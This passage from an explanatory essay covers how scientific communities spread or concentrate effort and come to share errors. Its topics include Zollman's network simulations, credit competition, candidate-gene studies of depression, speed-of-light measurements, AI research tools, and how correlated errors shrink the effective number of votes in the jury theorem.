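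Sharing evidence prevents such cascades, but a community still gets evidence only about the hypotheses its members test. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) shows why this matters. Four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know well, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each works on whichever treatment seems more likely to be better. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who test it, C and D, both get mildly discouraging results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two-thirds.

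| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 (no test) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 (no test) | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The chance that both tests mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If that happens and everyone shares results, all four researchers go back to the old treatment. Working on the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have carried on testing the new treatment and might have corrected the mistake. Everyone reasons correctly from the evidence, but they all rely on the same two misleading results.

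Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In each round, researchers test the treatment they favour and update their beliefs using their own results and those of the researchers they are linked to. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better. Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each arrangement. Researchers in a circle, each linked only to two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than researchers who were all linked to each other, but the fully linked groups were much faster.

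The same trade-off appeared when Zollman tried every possible network of three to six people. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. In sparse networks, a run of bad results misleads fewer researchers. When only one researcher was still testing the better treatment, a fully linked group of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody testing it a round later.

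Research communities can benefit from what philosophers call transient diversity. *Theory-Choice, Transient Diversity and the Efficiency of Scientific Inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2019) describes it as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough to find the best one and then agree on it.

Zollman's standard historical example of harm from too much communication is the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Researchers abandoned it in the mid-twentieth century, though it turned out to be largely right. The usual explanation is that a large study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer had found no bacteria in the stomach. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) disputes this account of Palmer's influence. It argues that the case does not show harm from too much communication and that other historical examples may be hard to find. That leaves simulations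 as the main support for Zollman's argument.

### How general is the effect?

The simulations' results depend heavily on their settings. In Zollman's, the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round. A batch of 1,000 trials makes the new treatment look worse than the old one about 46 per cent of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) raised the new treatment's success rate and kept everything else the same. At 51 per cent, six researchers in a circle did only about two percentage points better than six who were all linked. At 53 per cent, where fewer than 3 per cent of batches make the new treatment look worse, the circle had no advantage.

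The effect also shrank with more data per round and, beyond a certain group size, with more researchers. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully linked group settled on the better treatment 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The circle did so 100 per cent of the time but took 1,977 rounds on average. At 1,000 trials per researcher per round, the circle needed nearly 200 million more trials for a success rate less than 1 percentage point higher.

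Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication is poor advice. Adding researchers or collecting more data per round improves reliability in less time. A community that can do neither is short of data, so its members need one another's results. Researchers also can't know in advance how small the difference between two theories is, because that is what they are trying to find out.

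This seems right as practical advice. Zollman's effect still matters, though, because it is fairly common for a few laboratories to be looking for a small difference with limited data. Rosenstock and colleagues also accept that transient diversity is valuable across many models, but they object to using sparse communication to achieve it.

### Keeping a rival alive for long enough

Alternatively, researchers could spend some of their time on the option that looks worse. Rosenstock and colleagues re-examined a model in which agents do this at random. When agents explored 5 per cent of the time, those linked in a circle did better than a fully linked group. At 35 per cent, the fully linked group did better, because nobody could abandon an option completely and everyone benefited from everyone else's data. But a researcher who explores gives up time on the option that looks better, while the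 whole community benefits from the results, so individuals left to themselves may explore too little.

According to Zollman's survey, diversity lasts longer if researchers start with unreasonably strong opinions, ignore certain groups of colleagues, or favour evidence for what they already believe. All of these delay agreement, and some can leave a community permanently divided.

*Better than Best* (Wu 2024) compares groups whose members always copy the best solution they know of with groups whose members copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own. The groups that chose at random could end up with better results because their members did not all adopt the same solution.

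Which hypothesis researchers pursue also depends on what they tell each other. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated agents that each consider two theories of combustion and track separately what each theory predicts and how much they trust it. Half the agents observed gas uptake, for which the two theories started with the same prediction, and half observed changes in mass, for which the theories started with opposite predictions. When the agents shared only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers favoured the old phlogiston theory and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared how much they trusted each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing only predictions therefore preserved support for both theories, but in this case it left half the agents favouring the wrong one.

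Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that any method of maintaining diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. One option they find promising is for funding bodies to coordinate research topics, which would not require anyone to be stubborn or badly informed.

### Competing for credit

Scientists might also pursue different hypotheses for selfish reasons. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that competition for credit can divide a community's effort better than a pure love of truth, and Michael Strevens developed the argument in 2003. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Strevens thought this suited science because making the same discovery again adds little for society.

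In a small example, ten researchers want to solve a problem that exactly one of two approaches, A or B, can solve. A has a 60 per cent chance of being the right approach. With the right approach, each researcher has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and everyone using it is equally likely to be first.

If all ten researchers chose A, the approach most likely to be right, the community would solve the problem just under 60 per cent of the time. Each would have only a 6 per cent chance of the credit, while the first to switch to B would have a 20 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.5). Researchers who want credit therefore move to B until nobody can gain by moving, which happens with six on A and four on B. Each researcher on A then has a 9.8 per cent chance of the credit, and each on B has a 9.4 per cent chance. The community now succeeds 96.6 per cent of the time, and the best possible split,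 five and five, would add only 0.3 percentage points.

The same incentive produces crowding when one approach is a stronger favourite.

| Chance that A is right | Each researcher's chance with the right approach | Split under competition (A and B) | Community's chance | Best split (A and B) | Community's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 6 and 4 | 96.6% | 5 and 5 | 96.9% |
| 80% | 50% | 9 and 1 | 89.8% | 6 and 4 | 97.5% |
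| 80% | 5% | 10 and 0 | 32.1% | 10 and 0 | 32.1% |

When hypothesis A has an 80 per cent chance of being right and the problem is fairly easy, nine researchers work on A. The ninth adds almost nothing to A's chance of success but has the same chance of the credit as the others. If one of the nine moved to hypothesis B, the community's chance of success would rise by nearly five percentage points, but that researcher's chance of the credit would fall from 8.9 to 7.5 per cent. Competition for credit does spread researchers across hypotheses, but the resulting division may be far from the best one.

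Zollman instead objected that Kitcher's solution asks scientists to work on theories they believe are wrong. In the example, the four researchers on B all think A is more likely to be right. This doesn't seem very troubling, since a researcher can work honestly on an approach with a 40 per cent chance. A more practical problem is that the researchers need to know the odds and how many rivals they have. If they all overrate A, competition will not correct the error.

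### When it pays to concentrate

Crowding is sometimes the best use of a community's effort. When a problem is hard and one approach is the clear favourite, nearly everyone may need to work on that approach. In the last row of the table, each researcher has only a 5 per cent chance of success even with the right approach, so a tenth person on A still adds more to the chance of a solution than a first person on B. That chance is 32 per cent if everyone works on A, compared with 23 per cent if they are divided equally.

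Dropping a weak hypothesis also saves time and money. In Zollman's model, when the new treatment is the worse one, every community eventually settles on the old one, and extra links between researchers only speed this up. If most new ideas in a field are bad, quick communication will usually save effort and only occasionally cause researchers to abandon a good idea. In medicine, continuing to test a weak hypothesis may also mean giving more patients the worse treatment.

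The danger is greatest when a community abandons a hypothesis completely and has no other way of learning about it. Keeping one researcher on the hypothesis can prevent this with little or no loss in the community's chance of success. In the table's second row, having one of the ten researchers work on B raises that chance by ten percentage points compared with having all ten on A. But if each researcher's chance of success is only 5 per cent, moving one person to B lowers the community's chance by about one and a half points.

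### One adviser for everyone

An AI tool that many researchers consult could make their work more alike even if they never look at each other's. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated this with an NK landscape, a standard model of search in which a strategy consists of N decisions and the value of each depends on K others. Their communities have 100 researchers, each with a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions. For a team developing a drug, these might include which features to use in computer screening and which animal to test on. K is five or nine, so a change that helps one team may harm another with different decisions in place.

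In each round, a researcher does one of three things:

- With a probability of 10 or 20 per cent, the researcher looks at colleagues in a random network and copies the most successful one's whole strategy, if it would be an improvement.
- Otherwise the researcher may try changing one decision from a personal area of expertise, which covers 5, 10 or 15 of the 20.
- Or the researcher may ask an AI tool, which can advise on only ten of the decisions, the computational ones.

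Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their overall result. Advice they reject still uses up the round.

The basic AI tool gives everyone the computational settings of the researcher currently doing best. Whether this helps depends largely on the problem's modularity, which is how far the computational decisions can be treated separately from the others. If each decision's value depends on itself and nine others, a modularity of 0.6 means that on average six of those ten are in the same half of the strategy as the decision itself, and a modularity of 1 means that the two halves are separate problems.

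When a problem's modularity was 0.8 or more, communities with the AI tool finished with better strategies than communities without it, especially if they used it lightly or moderately. At 0.7 or below, the tool made little difference at best and did harm when researchers used it often. It reduced the diversity of strategies in every case, by 25 per cent on average. On highly modular problems this loss was often worthwhile, because researchers were converging on computational settings that would work for most of them.

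Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways the advice does harm. First, the leader's settings give everyone a quick improvement, and the community settles on them before anyone has found something better, much as in Zollman's fully linked groups. Second, when the leader's settings do not suit a researcher's other decisions, asking for them wastes a round that the researcher could have used to explore. Communities whose members could explore only five decisions on their own kept a small benefit to the end, because the tool filled gaps in their expertise. Communities whose members could explore fifteen also made early gains, but often finished worse off than they would have without the tool.

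One remedy is to give different people different advice. A version of the tool did this by picking a researcher at random from the top tenth and passing on that person's settings. This worked well on fully modular problems, even when people used it heavily. On less modular problems it ranged from useless to harmful, because picking the researcher at random doesn't make the settings any more likely to suit the person asking.

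Personalized advice worked on a much wider range of problems. This tool recommended the one computational change that would most improve a researcher's whole strategy. Communities using it did better than those without AI on a broad range of problems, including those where uniform advice had failed. With light use, they kept as much diversity as communities without AI or slightly more, since researchers with different strategies received different recommendations. In another test, the tool again copied a colleague's entire set of computational settings, but chose the colleague whose settings would work best with the researcher's other decisions. This version also clearly beat uniform advice, which suggests that personalization accounted for most of the difference.

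The gains from personalized advice were smaller on fully modular problems. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest that researchers can get stuck on a mediocre solution by taking the best single step each time, and that they spend too much effort on computational decisions the tool could handle. Communities did better when the tool recommended two changes at once, and also when members focused their own exploration on decisions the tool could not advise on.

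These results probably overstate the benefit of personalized advice. The tool has access to a researcher's whole strategy, including habits that real laboratories rarely write down, and to the exact value of each change. Performance fell only slightly when the tool sometimes recommended a random change, but even then the researchers could tell at once whether a change had helped. Bad advice therefore wasted at most one round, whereas a real team might publish several papers before discovering that a recommended method was wrong. The simulation also leaves out competition for priority, so it does not test whether researchers racing for credit would use such a tool more than is good for their field.

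## Crowding and shared error in real research fields

The builder of a simulation decides which hypothesis is right, and so can see immediately when too many simulated researchers have chosen a wrong one. In a real field, nobody knows at the time which hypothesis is right. Researchers may crowd onto a topic because others have, but also because it is important or easy to study, and a count of papers does not distinguish these reasons. Crowding is easier to recognise after better evidence has shown that a popular hypothesis or an accepted value was wrong.

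### Familiar genes and molecules

Most research on human genes concerns a small minority of them. In 2018 Thomas Stoeger and colleagues found that a few chemical, physical and biological properties of a gene, combined with knowledge of similar genes in laboratory organisms, largely predicted how many papers biologists had written about it. The same information predicted when the first paper appeared and how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on the gene.

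This partly supports the innocent explanation, because some of those properties make a gene easier to study. But Stoeger and colleagues also found genes that seem important and that researchers have mostly ignored, so importance doesn't fully explain the pattern. Genes that were studied early may stay popular because each study produces data and tools that make the next one easier. This gives a laboratory a sensible reason to choose a well-known gene, but if every laboratory does so, the neglected genes stay hard to study.

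In 2015 Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues found something similar for molecules. They treated published discoveries as links in a network of chemicals, and used millions of biomedical papers and patents from a 30-year period to infer how researchers choose which link to look for next. Researchers mostly looked for links around molecules that already had many, and they became more cautious over time. In simulations, this strategy worked well while most of the network was unexplored, but riskier strategies explored a mature network much more efficiently. However, the model uses a molecule's number of links as a measure of its importance, so it cannot distinguish important molecules from merely famous ones.

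Neither study shows that researchers on popular topics were mistaken. The history of research on depression does.

### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37 per cent of the variation in liability to depression. In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers tested a few candidate genes, whose known functions suggested a role in the illness. The favourite was SLC6A4, the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants act on. One stretch of this gene, called 5-HTTLPR, has a short and a long version, which laboratories could tell apart fairly easily.

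The first reports were promising, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues offered a possible explanation. They reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with the short version, so a study that ignored stress might miss the gene's effect. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by July 2018. Other researchers looked at different variants within the same genes. Both ideas were reasonable, and both gave researchers a reason to keep studying the same genes.

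*The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 a search for articles on genetic association and major depression returned more than 1,500 results. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, though much of the work concerned only a few. Geneticists later identified candidate-gene studies of depression from 1991 to 2016, and 38 per cent of these examined 5-HTTLPR. Research teams often reported conflicting results, which they tried to resolve by pooling many studies in meta-analyses. Seven of 26 genes, including SLC6A4, were statistically significant in at least one meta-analysis.

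In 2019 a group of geneticists tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression, using data from 621,214 people, with at least 62,000 in every analysis. They registered their plan in advance. For 16 of the genes, they tested whether the variant that earlier studies had favoured was associated with up to eight measures of depression. They also checked whether childhood abuse, adult trauma or poverty changed the effect of any variant.

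Only one variant, in the gene COMT, passed the study's threshold for a direct effect. Each copy changed the score for current symptoms by less than 2 per cent, an effect that would take over 100,000 people to detect reliably. 5-HTTLPR had no detectable effect, with or without stress, and none of the other variants interacted with people's circumstances. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

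Defenders of candidate genes had long objected that large surveys measure depression crudely. The geneticists therefore simulated a survey, setting half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma by coin toss. Even with this much error, a study of this size would almost certainly have found effects as large as those in the early papers. The real data also showed the expected effects of hardship, with childhood trauma raising the odds of depression by about 66 per cent. Participants were mostly recalling past events, and the UK sample included only people of European ancestry, but it is hard to see how either limitation could have hidden effects as large as earlier teams had reported.

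### Why so many positive results meant so little

The studies were far too small to detect realistic effects. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the strongest single variant in a genome-wide survey of depression. Among 103 psychiatric studies of candidate genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, the median sample was 345. A study of that size would produce a significant result for the strongest variant about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a variant with no effect. A positive result was therefore almost as likely if the gene did nothing as if it had a realistic effect, and even a long series of such results would provide little evidence that it had one.

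The results leaned the same way because the teams shared a way of turning chance into positive results. Small samples do not explain the pattern, because chance errors in separate samples are independent. If a gene has no effect, about 95 per cent of properly run tests should find nothing. But suppose 200 teams study such a gene, and each can analyse its data in ten independent ways, for instance by using different definitions of depression or stress. The chance that at least one analysis is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, so about 80 teams get a positive result. If journals publish all of those papers and a quarter of the rest, the literature contains 110 papers, of which 73 per cent report an effect.

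The published record looks much like this. Of the 103 studies, 65 per cent reported positive results. New findings were significant 96 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for replication attempts, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. A meta-analysis of the papers could reduce the random error, but it could not recover the unpublished results.

Many teams also failed to account properly for differences in ancestry, which can make an irrelevant gene look important if the gene and depression are both more common in one group. Others left necessary terms out of their statistical models when testing for interactions with stress. The missing terms may have mattered less, because the geneticists repeated their analysis with the faulty models in 2019 and found no additional significant results.

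Finally, all the teams relied on the same guess about biology, that a few common variants would have large effects. The guess was defensible when the work began, and cost gave researchers good reason to start with a few genes. These reasons excuse the later work much less, because genome-wide surveys had by then repeatedly found only tiny effects. Researchers still study candidate genes. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers studies of whether such genes change the effect of exercise, and warns that studies of this type often had modest samples and many possible analyses.

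### The speed of light

Physicists measuring the speed of light had thousands of readings and still agreed on a wrong value. The most influential result of the 1930s came from an experiment that Albert Michelson began and two colleagues finished after his death. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* lists the measurements that followed. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty, or error bar, which for most of these results is one standard deviation. About two-thirds of good measurements should fall within that distance of the truth.

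| Year | Measurement | Speed (km per second) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | ±4 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | ±2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 |
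| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s, so Raymond Birge's 1942 recommendation was too low by about four times its stated uncertainty. In 1957, Birge counted eight results from the earlier period, by six investigators who had used four completely different methods. The results agreed with one another about twice as well as their error bars implied. Different methods should have had different faults, and Birge was surprised that the remaining errors all had the same direction and roughly the same size.

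Better methods eventually corrected the value, but they cannot explain why earlier measurements agreed on the wrong number. Part of the problem was the error bar on the 1935 result, which Birge calculated after excluding the more scattered readings as bad. Including all the readings raises the uncertainty from 6 to about 13, which puts the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations from the 1935 result.

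The correction came partly from outside the laboratory. In the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, but the official speed of light gave them slightly wrong distances. A value of 299,787.6 removed most of the discrepancy. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting a similar American system for surveying, compared radar distances with distances measured on the ground and obtained 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair had independently analysed the same discrepancy for the US Army Map Service and obtained 299,792.3. The ground surveys provided an outside check because their distances did not depend on what physicists expected the speed of light to be.

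### Stopping when the answer looks right

Birge thought the cause lay in how experimenters look for mistakes. A new precision instrument usually has many faults, and its first results are far from the accepted value. Birge wrote that the experimenter finds and corrects one fault after another until the result comes close to that value, and then "he stops!"

This rule can make unrelated errors match. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 but the accepted value is 90. Two laboratories use different instruments, each with three faults that raise or lower its readings. Each laboratory corrects its faults in the order listed and stops once its result is within 3 of the accepted value.

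| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the three faults | +9, −7, −4 | −20, +3, −8 |
| First reading | 98 | 75 |
| After correcting one fault | 89 (stops) | 95 |
| After correcting two faults | – | 92 (stops) |
| If it had corrected all three | 100 | 100 |

The laboratories publish 89 and 92, which seem to confirm each other and the accepted value. The laboratories share no equipment or faults, but their errors match because both compared their results with the accepted value and stopped looking for faults when they came close to it. Laboratory 1's first reading was nearly right, and its one correction, though valid, made the result less accurate.

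Everyone in this example is honest, and every correction fixes a real error. It can also be reasonable to check surprising results more carefully, since they are more often wrong. The harm comes from checking expected results less carefully.

Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a case in which hearing about another result may have changed what an experimenter reported. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, the g-factor, which they expected to be 1. They obtained 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

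Experimenters can avoid steering towards an expected value by analysing data blind. Someone adds a secret number to the data, and the team learns the number and subtracts it only after making all its corrections. Jeng describes how a group led by William Fairbank, searching for particles called free quarks, measured electric charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 in units of the electron's charge, closely matching the multiples of one-third that theory predicted. When the group ran a blind analysis, it obtained 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted no major theory. In a recent measurement of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, physicists at Fermilab hid one offset in the apparatus's clock and gave each of six analysis groups its own additional offset. Isaac points out that this prevents the groups from steering towards one another's results as well as towards the published value. It does not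 remove a fault in apparatus that all six groups rely on.

Researchers can also make the same error because they rely on the same faulty input. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) recall in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was wrong by three standard deviations because of a bad figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated the experiment with that figure would have reproduced the error.

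### Thousands of measurements

Other physical constants had the same problem as the speed of light. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared published values of many constants with later ones, using a surprise index. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) defines this index as the share of new results more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one. It should be about 2 per cent. A summary on the blog Overcoming Bias reports an index of 7 per cent for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of estimates, the index ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

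By contrast, one set of measurements varied less than expected. Physicists had repeatedly compared the theoretical unit of electrical resistance with the standard kept by the US National Bureau of Standards, and the ratio should have been exactly 1. According to Jeng, given the error bars, there was only a 1 in 200 chance that the results would cluster so closely around 1. This is better evidence of steering than a high surprise index, which could mean only that physicists underestimate faults they have not found.

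The same caution applies to the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. López-Corredoira (2024) analysed 163 values from 1976 to 2019 and found that a standard measure of their scatter was 580, when accurate error bars would give about 162. The error bars would have to be almost twice as wide to account for the scatter. This shows that astronomers were overconfident, but not that they copied one another.

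Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, pairing measurements of the same quantity. The table shows how often the two measurements in a pair differed by more than two or five times their combined uncertainty.

| Measurements | More than 2 apart | More than 5 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
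| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

In the last row, many laboratories measured the same object or sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. They disagreed most, as one would expect if expectations elsewhere discourage people from reporting unusual values. But the kind of measurement matters too. When national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, large disagreements were about as rare as in particle physics, while their chemical analyses differed much more. The difficulty of chemical analysis may explain a good part of the gap.

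Bailey's evidence on dates is more telling. In the physics data, though not in the medical data, two measurements were more likely to agree if they appeared close together in time. Better instruments alone should not produce this pattern, because Bailey divided the differences between measurements by their error bars, and better instruments reduce both. Either physicists were influenced by recent results or they were using the same methods as their contemporaries. Bailey could not tell which, but the errors are correlated in both cases, so the distinction matters little to someone relying on the agreement.

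Shared equipment can also cause shared errors, even when researchers have no expectations about the result. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider near Geneva, nobody realised that currents leaking from a nearby railway were disturbing its magnets and affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass. Different teams analysing collisions from that beam would all have been exposed to the disturbance.

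### AI tools and the range of topics

AI may affect crowding by changing what scientists choose to study. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026). They examined 41.3 million papers and used a language model to identify those that had used AI. Checked against papers labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875, where 1 would mean it found every paper that used AI and flagged no others. According to Physics World, the 41.3 million papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. Much of the evidence therefore concerns older forms of machine learning rather than chatbots or AI agents.

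According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations as those who did not, and they became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. Across science as a whole, AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. As in the credit race between two approaches, choices that help each researcher's career may not produce the best spread of effort.

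The career figures do not show that AI caused the success, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is also modest and could be harmless. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* reports that AI may draw research towards the areas richest in data. AI works best in those areas, so concentrating on them could be a good use of effort, at least for a time. It would be more worrying if scientists were abandoning important questions for lack of large datasets, but counting topics cannot show whether this is happening or whether the papers share mistakes.

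A narrower range could still be hard for scientists to notice. Fazelpour and colleagues discuss a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett that researchers may believe they are exploring every explanation when they are exploring only those their AI tools can handle. The tools also contain their developers' choices about how to turn a question into something measurable, which sources to consult and how to filter the results. Two teams using the same tool may adopt these choices without knowing that anyone made them, and if one choice is wrong, both teams can make the same mistake, even on different topics.

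## What a majority is worth when errors are correlated

The eight early measurements of the speed of light that Raymond Birge counted all erred in the same direction. Eight independent measurements, each as likely to be too high as too low, would do that about one time in 128. If the errors had been independent, their close agreement would have been strong evidence for the value. The mathematics of how much agreement is worth began with juries.

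### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. If the number of voters is kept odd, the majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct results settles near the coin's bias, which is more than half.

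Suppose reviewers each independently get a claim wrong 20 per cent of the time. With three reviewers, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. All three err in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³), and exactly two err in 9.6 per cent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8). With five reviewers, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and with eleven, 1.2 per cent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, since real electorates do make mistakes.

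Equal accuracy is one of those assumptions, and it matters even when errors are independent. If two reviewers who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time join one who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 11 per cent of the time, so the best reviewer would do better alone. The independence assumption causes more trouble because it fails in nearly every real group.

### The effective number of votes

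Suppose n judges estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero over many problems and have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error), and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. To find the variance of the judges' average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

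m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n gives 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and m approaches 1/ρ. As in the test of the Hubble mirror, averaging cannot remove the shared part of the error.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
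| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.2, which might seem low, no number of judges is worth more than five independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived the formula for estimates whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little. Survey statisticians use the same formula, and it also applies to votes that are either right or wrong. Using it this way, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI models were worth about two independent judges.

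Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, point out that a 1978 result by Hogarth is essentially equivalent. Hogarth's formula gives how closely the average opinion tracks the truth, and its ρ is the correlation between the experts' opinions, not between their errors. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. By Hogarth's formula, the average of all thirteen forecasts would correlate with the truth 1.26 times as strongly as a typical forecast did, and adding more similar forecasters could not raise that ratio above 1.29. The 0.60 should not be used in the formula for errors, however, because good forecasters agree partly by responding to the truth.

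The formula for errors assumes a plain average of equally accurate judges. Suppose nine of ten judges always make the same error and the tenth errs independently. The average correlation is 0.8, and the formula gives the panel a worth of 1.2 votes, which is correct if all ten have equal weight. Giving the tenth judge half the total weight would make the panel worth two votes. A majority vote gives the tenth judge no influence, since the other nine always outvote it.

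Kohli therefore checked the result with a second measure that does not require every pair to have the same correlation, and it gave almost the same answer. The assumption that errors average zero is harder to check. If every judge is always ten units too high, the average will be ten units too high even if the correlation is zero.

People rarely adjust for correlated errors on their own. The review *Majority rules* describes experiments that revealed the dependence between advisers in ways such as showing participants the advisers' past opinions. In one, the experimenters told participants that the forecasters' errors had a correlation of about 0.8, which means any number of them would be worth at most 1.25 independent forecasters. Across these studies, participants consistently failed to take the correlation into account.

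### False agreement between two checkers

With only two checkers, one can calculate directly how often both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they wrongly accept false claims. The covariance of their errors is the probability that both err minus p₁p₂, and the standard deviation of each checker's errors is √(p(1 − p)). Since the correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use:

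false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. If two checkers each wrongly accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 per cent of false claims. At a correlation of 0.4, the second term adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6 per cent, for a total of 4.6 per cent. The second checker then catches 54 per cent of the first one's mistakes, compared with 90 per cent if their errors were independent.

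One can also use the formula to weigh a second checker's accuracy against its independence. Suppose the first checker wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims. One candidate for second checker has the same error rate and a correlation of 0.2 with the first, so both would wrongly accept 2.8 per cent of false claims. The other candidate wrongly accepts only 2 per cent, all of which the first checker also accepts. Their correlation is 0.43, the highest these error rates allow, but they form the better pair because both wrongly accept only 2 per cent of false claims. The less accurate candidate would be the better choice only if its correlation with the first checker were below about 0.11.

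A fair comparison has to include how often each candidate rejects true claims, as well as how often it accepts false ones. A checker that rejected everything would never accept a false claim, but it would be useless.

### When everyone reads the same evidence

Jurors who never confer can still make the same mistake because they share evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the problem with a government that asks economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. If the public figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong, however many the government asks. A shared theoretical assumption, such as a low correlation between the prices of certain financial contracts, could have the same effect. In papers published between 1992 and 1995, Krishna Ladha proved versions of the jury theorem with a much weaker independence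 assumption.

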